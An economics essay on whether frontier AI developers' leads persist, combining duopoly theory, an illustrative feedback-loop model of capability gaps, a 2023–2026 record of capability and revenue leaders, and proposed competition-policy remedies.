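Later economists studied firms that compete repeatedly. In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) modeled two firms whose relative position depends on luck and on how hard each one works. They found that the gap between them tends to move in whichever direction makes the two firms better off in total.

Suppose a dominant firm earns $90 million and its weak rival $5 million, while two equal firms would earn $40 million each. Their combined profit is $95 million with a wide gap and $80 million with none, so the profit effect tends to widen the gap. The cost of effort also matters, since two evenly matched firms may have to spend heavily just to stay level. But in some of Budd and colleagues' simulations, the follower worked harder even though profits and the other effects favoured the leader.

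Athey and Schmutzler explain more directly why a leader might invest more. Suppose an improvement lets a developer charge each customer $1 more. The improvement is worth $60 million to a leader with 60 million customers and $20 million to a follower with 20 million. If it costs each of them $30 million, only the leader will pay for it.

In *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance*, Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in a laboratory, with people playing firms. Those who began with lower costs tended to extend their advantage. The participants also invested more than the theory predicted, which made the market even more concentrated.

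But the argument depends on the improvement costing both firms about the same. In AI, spillovers and distillation often make it cheaper for the follower. If copying cuts the follower's cost in the example to $10 million, the follower will pay for the improvement too.

A leader can also invest more every year without pulling away. Athey and Schmutzler point out that market shares can still become equal over time if the results of past investment lose value quickly enough. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries from one model to the next loses about 40% to 50% of its value each year. Older estimates for ordinary business research range from 10% to 40%, depending on the industry, so a lead in AI probably fades faster than a lead in most other industries.

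Luck also matters, because a follower that happens to overtake the leader gains the leader's stronger incentive to invest. This fits Anthropic's behaviour in 2026, when it spent far more on compute as it passed OpenAI in revenue.

### A small model of the loop

The model below combines these forces. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let g be the leader's capability gap, measured in months of progress. Three other numbers determine how it changes:

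- k is how strongly the gap raises the leader's spending relative to its rival's.
- a is how strongly that relative spending adds to the gap over a year.
- s is the share of the gap that the leader loses each year to spillovers.

Next year's gap is then

(1 − s + ak)g

so the lead grows only if ak is greater than s.

Suppose the leader is two months ahead, and each month of lead lets it spend 20% more than its rival, so it spends 40% more. With s = 0.5, spillovers remove one month of the lead. If every extra 10% of spending adds 0.15 months (ak = 0.3), the leader gains 0.6 months, and its lead shrinks to 1.6 months by the end of the year. If every extra 10% adds 0.4 months instead (ak = 0.8), the leader gains 1.6 months, and its lead grows to 2.6 months.

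Now suppose a training run fails in the first year and sets the leader back three months, as in the earlier example of a run that had to restart. Negative numbers in the table mean the rival is ahead.

| Year | ak = 0.3 | ak = 0.3, with a failed run | ak = 0.8 | ak = 0.8, with a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | –1.4 | 2.6 | –0.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | –1.1 | 3.4 | –0.5 |
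| 3 | 1.0 | –0.9 | 4.4 | –0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | –0.7 | 5.7 | –0.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | –0.6 | 7.4 | –1.1 |

When ak is 0.3, the failure puts the rival ahead, but the two developers then converge. When ak is 0.8, the rival's small lead starts to grow through the same loop that would have given the original leader a seven-month advantage.

The leader loses its lead only if the failure comes early. A failure in the second year would set it back three months, reducing its lead at the end of that year from 3.4 months to 0.4. The rival's runs can also fail. If each developer has a 30% chance of failure in the first year and the causes are unrelated, there is a 21% chance that only the leader fails.

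Some advantages don't depend on who currently has the better model. Google has its advertising profits, and US developers have easier access to chips than Chinese developers do. If such an advantage adds one month to the gap each year, with s = 0.5 and ak = 0.3, the gap settles at five months, because a fifth of it disappears each year and a fifth of five months is the one month added. This would explain why developers with a tenth of the compute have stayed roughly the same number of months behind.

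Nobody has measured a, k or s for frontier developers. Zhang and colleagues estimate an annual loss of 40% to 50%, which is close to the 0.5 used here, but their estimate is of lost commercial value, and s measures the gap between two developers.

There is better reason to think that k has been low. OpenAI could still raise money while losing its lead in revenue, and Meta paid for its recovery with advertising money. As long as investors or profitable parent companies support developers that fall behind, a lead in capability produces only a small lead in spending. If investors became less enthusiastic, k would rise, and AI that speeds up research could raise a.

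### Who actually led

The record since 2023 is a rough test of these theories. The capability column combines several kinds of evidence, including users' votes and benchmark scores, so nearby rows aren't strictly comparable. The entries for 2023 and 2024 come from Korinek and Vipra.

| Date | Ahead in capability | Ahead in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | OpenAI, by a wide margin | OpenAI |
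| March 2024 | Anthropic, briefly | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | Google, briefly | OpenAI |
| November 2024 | OpenAI, narrowly | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Google | OpenAI |
| January 2026 | OpenAI, on a test of office work | OpenAI |
| Spring 2026 | Split, with different developers ahead on science and health questions | Anthropic |
| Early September 2026 | Anthropic and Meta, both above OpenAI's new model | Anthropic |
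| Late November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic level | Probably Anthropic |

The lead in capability had changed hands at least five times by November 2025. A weak feedback loop with a lot of luck fits that record much better than the alternatives. A theory in which the leader steadily pulls away can't explain it, and the model with ak = 0.8 can only if failures were frequent and well timed.

The lead in revenue was far more stable and changed only once. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, together had 69% of the market, and Google had 7%. OpenAI then stayed ahead in revenue for more than two years while other developers repeatedly matched or beat its models. Most of its customers were evidently slower to switch developers than customers on OpenRouter, where Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. ChatGPT's subscribers probably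 account for much of the difference.

Anthropic's lead in revenue is also too recent to show whether such leads now last. It has survived several months in which rivals' models were as good as Anthropic's, but OpenAI's lead also survived such a period before OpenAI lost it.

### A stable group without a stable leader

A market can have a fixed group of leaders whose order keeps changing. In November 2024, the four highest-ranked developers were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Two years later, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still among the leaders and Meta had come close. xAI had dropped out of the group and was renting its chips to Anthropic.

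Entry has been easy below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 organisations with models on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, and most of the newcomers released open-weight models. Entering the top group is much harder. xAI managed it within 17 months of its founding, with backing from one of the richest people in the world, but then fell back.

Large fixed costs explain a lead that changes hands among a few companies better than they explain a single winner. If the market can pay for only three or four frontier research programmes, most companies can't enter, but those already competing can still overtake one another. Anthropic's 2023 prediction was partly right in this sense, though Meta's recovery and the Chinese developers' short lag count against it.

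Having only a few suppliers could still harm customers, because three could stop competing on price more easily than twenty, either by agreement or by following one another's prices without agreeing to. There is little sign of this so far, as developers keep releasing better models within weeks of one another.

### What competition policy could do

Competition authorities began examining AI early. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2024. That July, US, UK and EU authorities issued a joint statement about control over chips and data, and about partnerships that might weaken competition. Scholars have since proposed various remedies, each with drawbacks.

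Korinek and Vipra want authorities to review mergers and partnerships, including deals that work like takeovers but aren't called that. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. But partnerships with big companies have also created competitors. Anthropic would have had a much harder time overtaking OpenAI without money and chips from Amazon and Google.

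Common technical standards would make it easier for businesses to switch models, and services that offer several chatbots for one fee would make it easier for everyone else. Programmers already switch easily, so most of the benefit would go to chatbot subscribers and large companies. Easier switching also gives developers less time to earn back what they spent on a model.

**Sharing data and research.** Authorities could require developers to share training data or publish their methods, which would raise s in the model above. Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that sharing data can conflict with privacy law and that spreading powerful methods or open-weight models can be unsafe. Developers also have less reason to fund research if they have to publish what they discover.

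To widen access to computing power, Corrigan wants more competition among the companies that rent it out, and INET's *Neural Network Effects* suggests publicly funded compute for universities and small developers. Public money would help with research but is unlikely to create a frontier competitor, since frontier data centres cost tens of billions of dollars. Rules that force cloud companies to serve every developer on equal terms would be cheaper, but they might make those companies less willing to build data centres.

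**Regulating developers like utilities.** Narechania and his fellow legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman have suggested that governments consider controlling prices and quality, as they do for electricity, or create a public alternative. Goldstein and Salib object that this would discourage innovation in an industry where quality is already rising and prices are falling. Regulated prices would also be hard to keep up to date. If the price of a given level of ability falls by 70% in a year, a regulated price that was fair at the start would be more than three times the fair price by the end.

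Goldstein and Salib recommend no action for now. They rely on an argument associated with the Nobel laureates Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, that temporary monopoly profits give companies a reason to innovate. Zhang and colleagues offer some support. They calculate that the benefit customers get from new models, beyond what they pay, is larger than what developers gain by taking business from one another, which suggests that developers invest too little. The result depends on simple assumptions about demand and pricing, and the calculation leaves out safety.

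Corrigan thinks waiting is dangerous because the market is already beginning to settle around a few large companies. He accepts that too much competition can reduce innovation, but says too little can do the same, as AT&T's unused inventions showed. The lead has changed hands over the past three years, which supports Goldstein and Salib's view, but a change in the loop could be hard to notice in time. Even with ak at 0.8, a two-month lead grows by less than three weeks in the first year, less than the uncertainty in most estimates of who is ahead.
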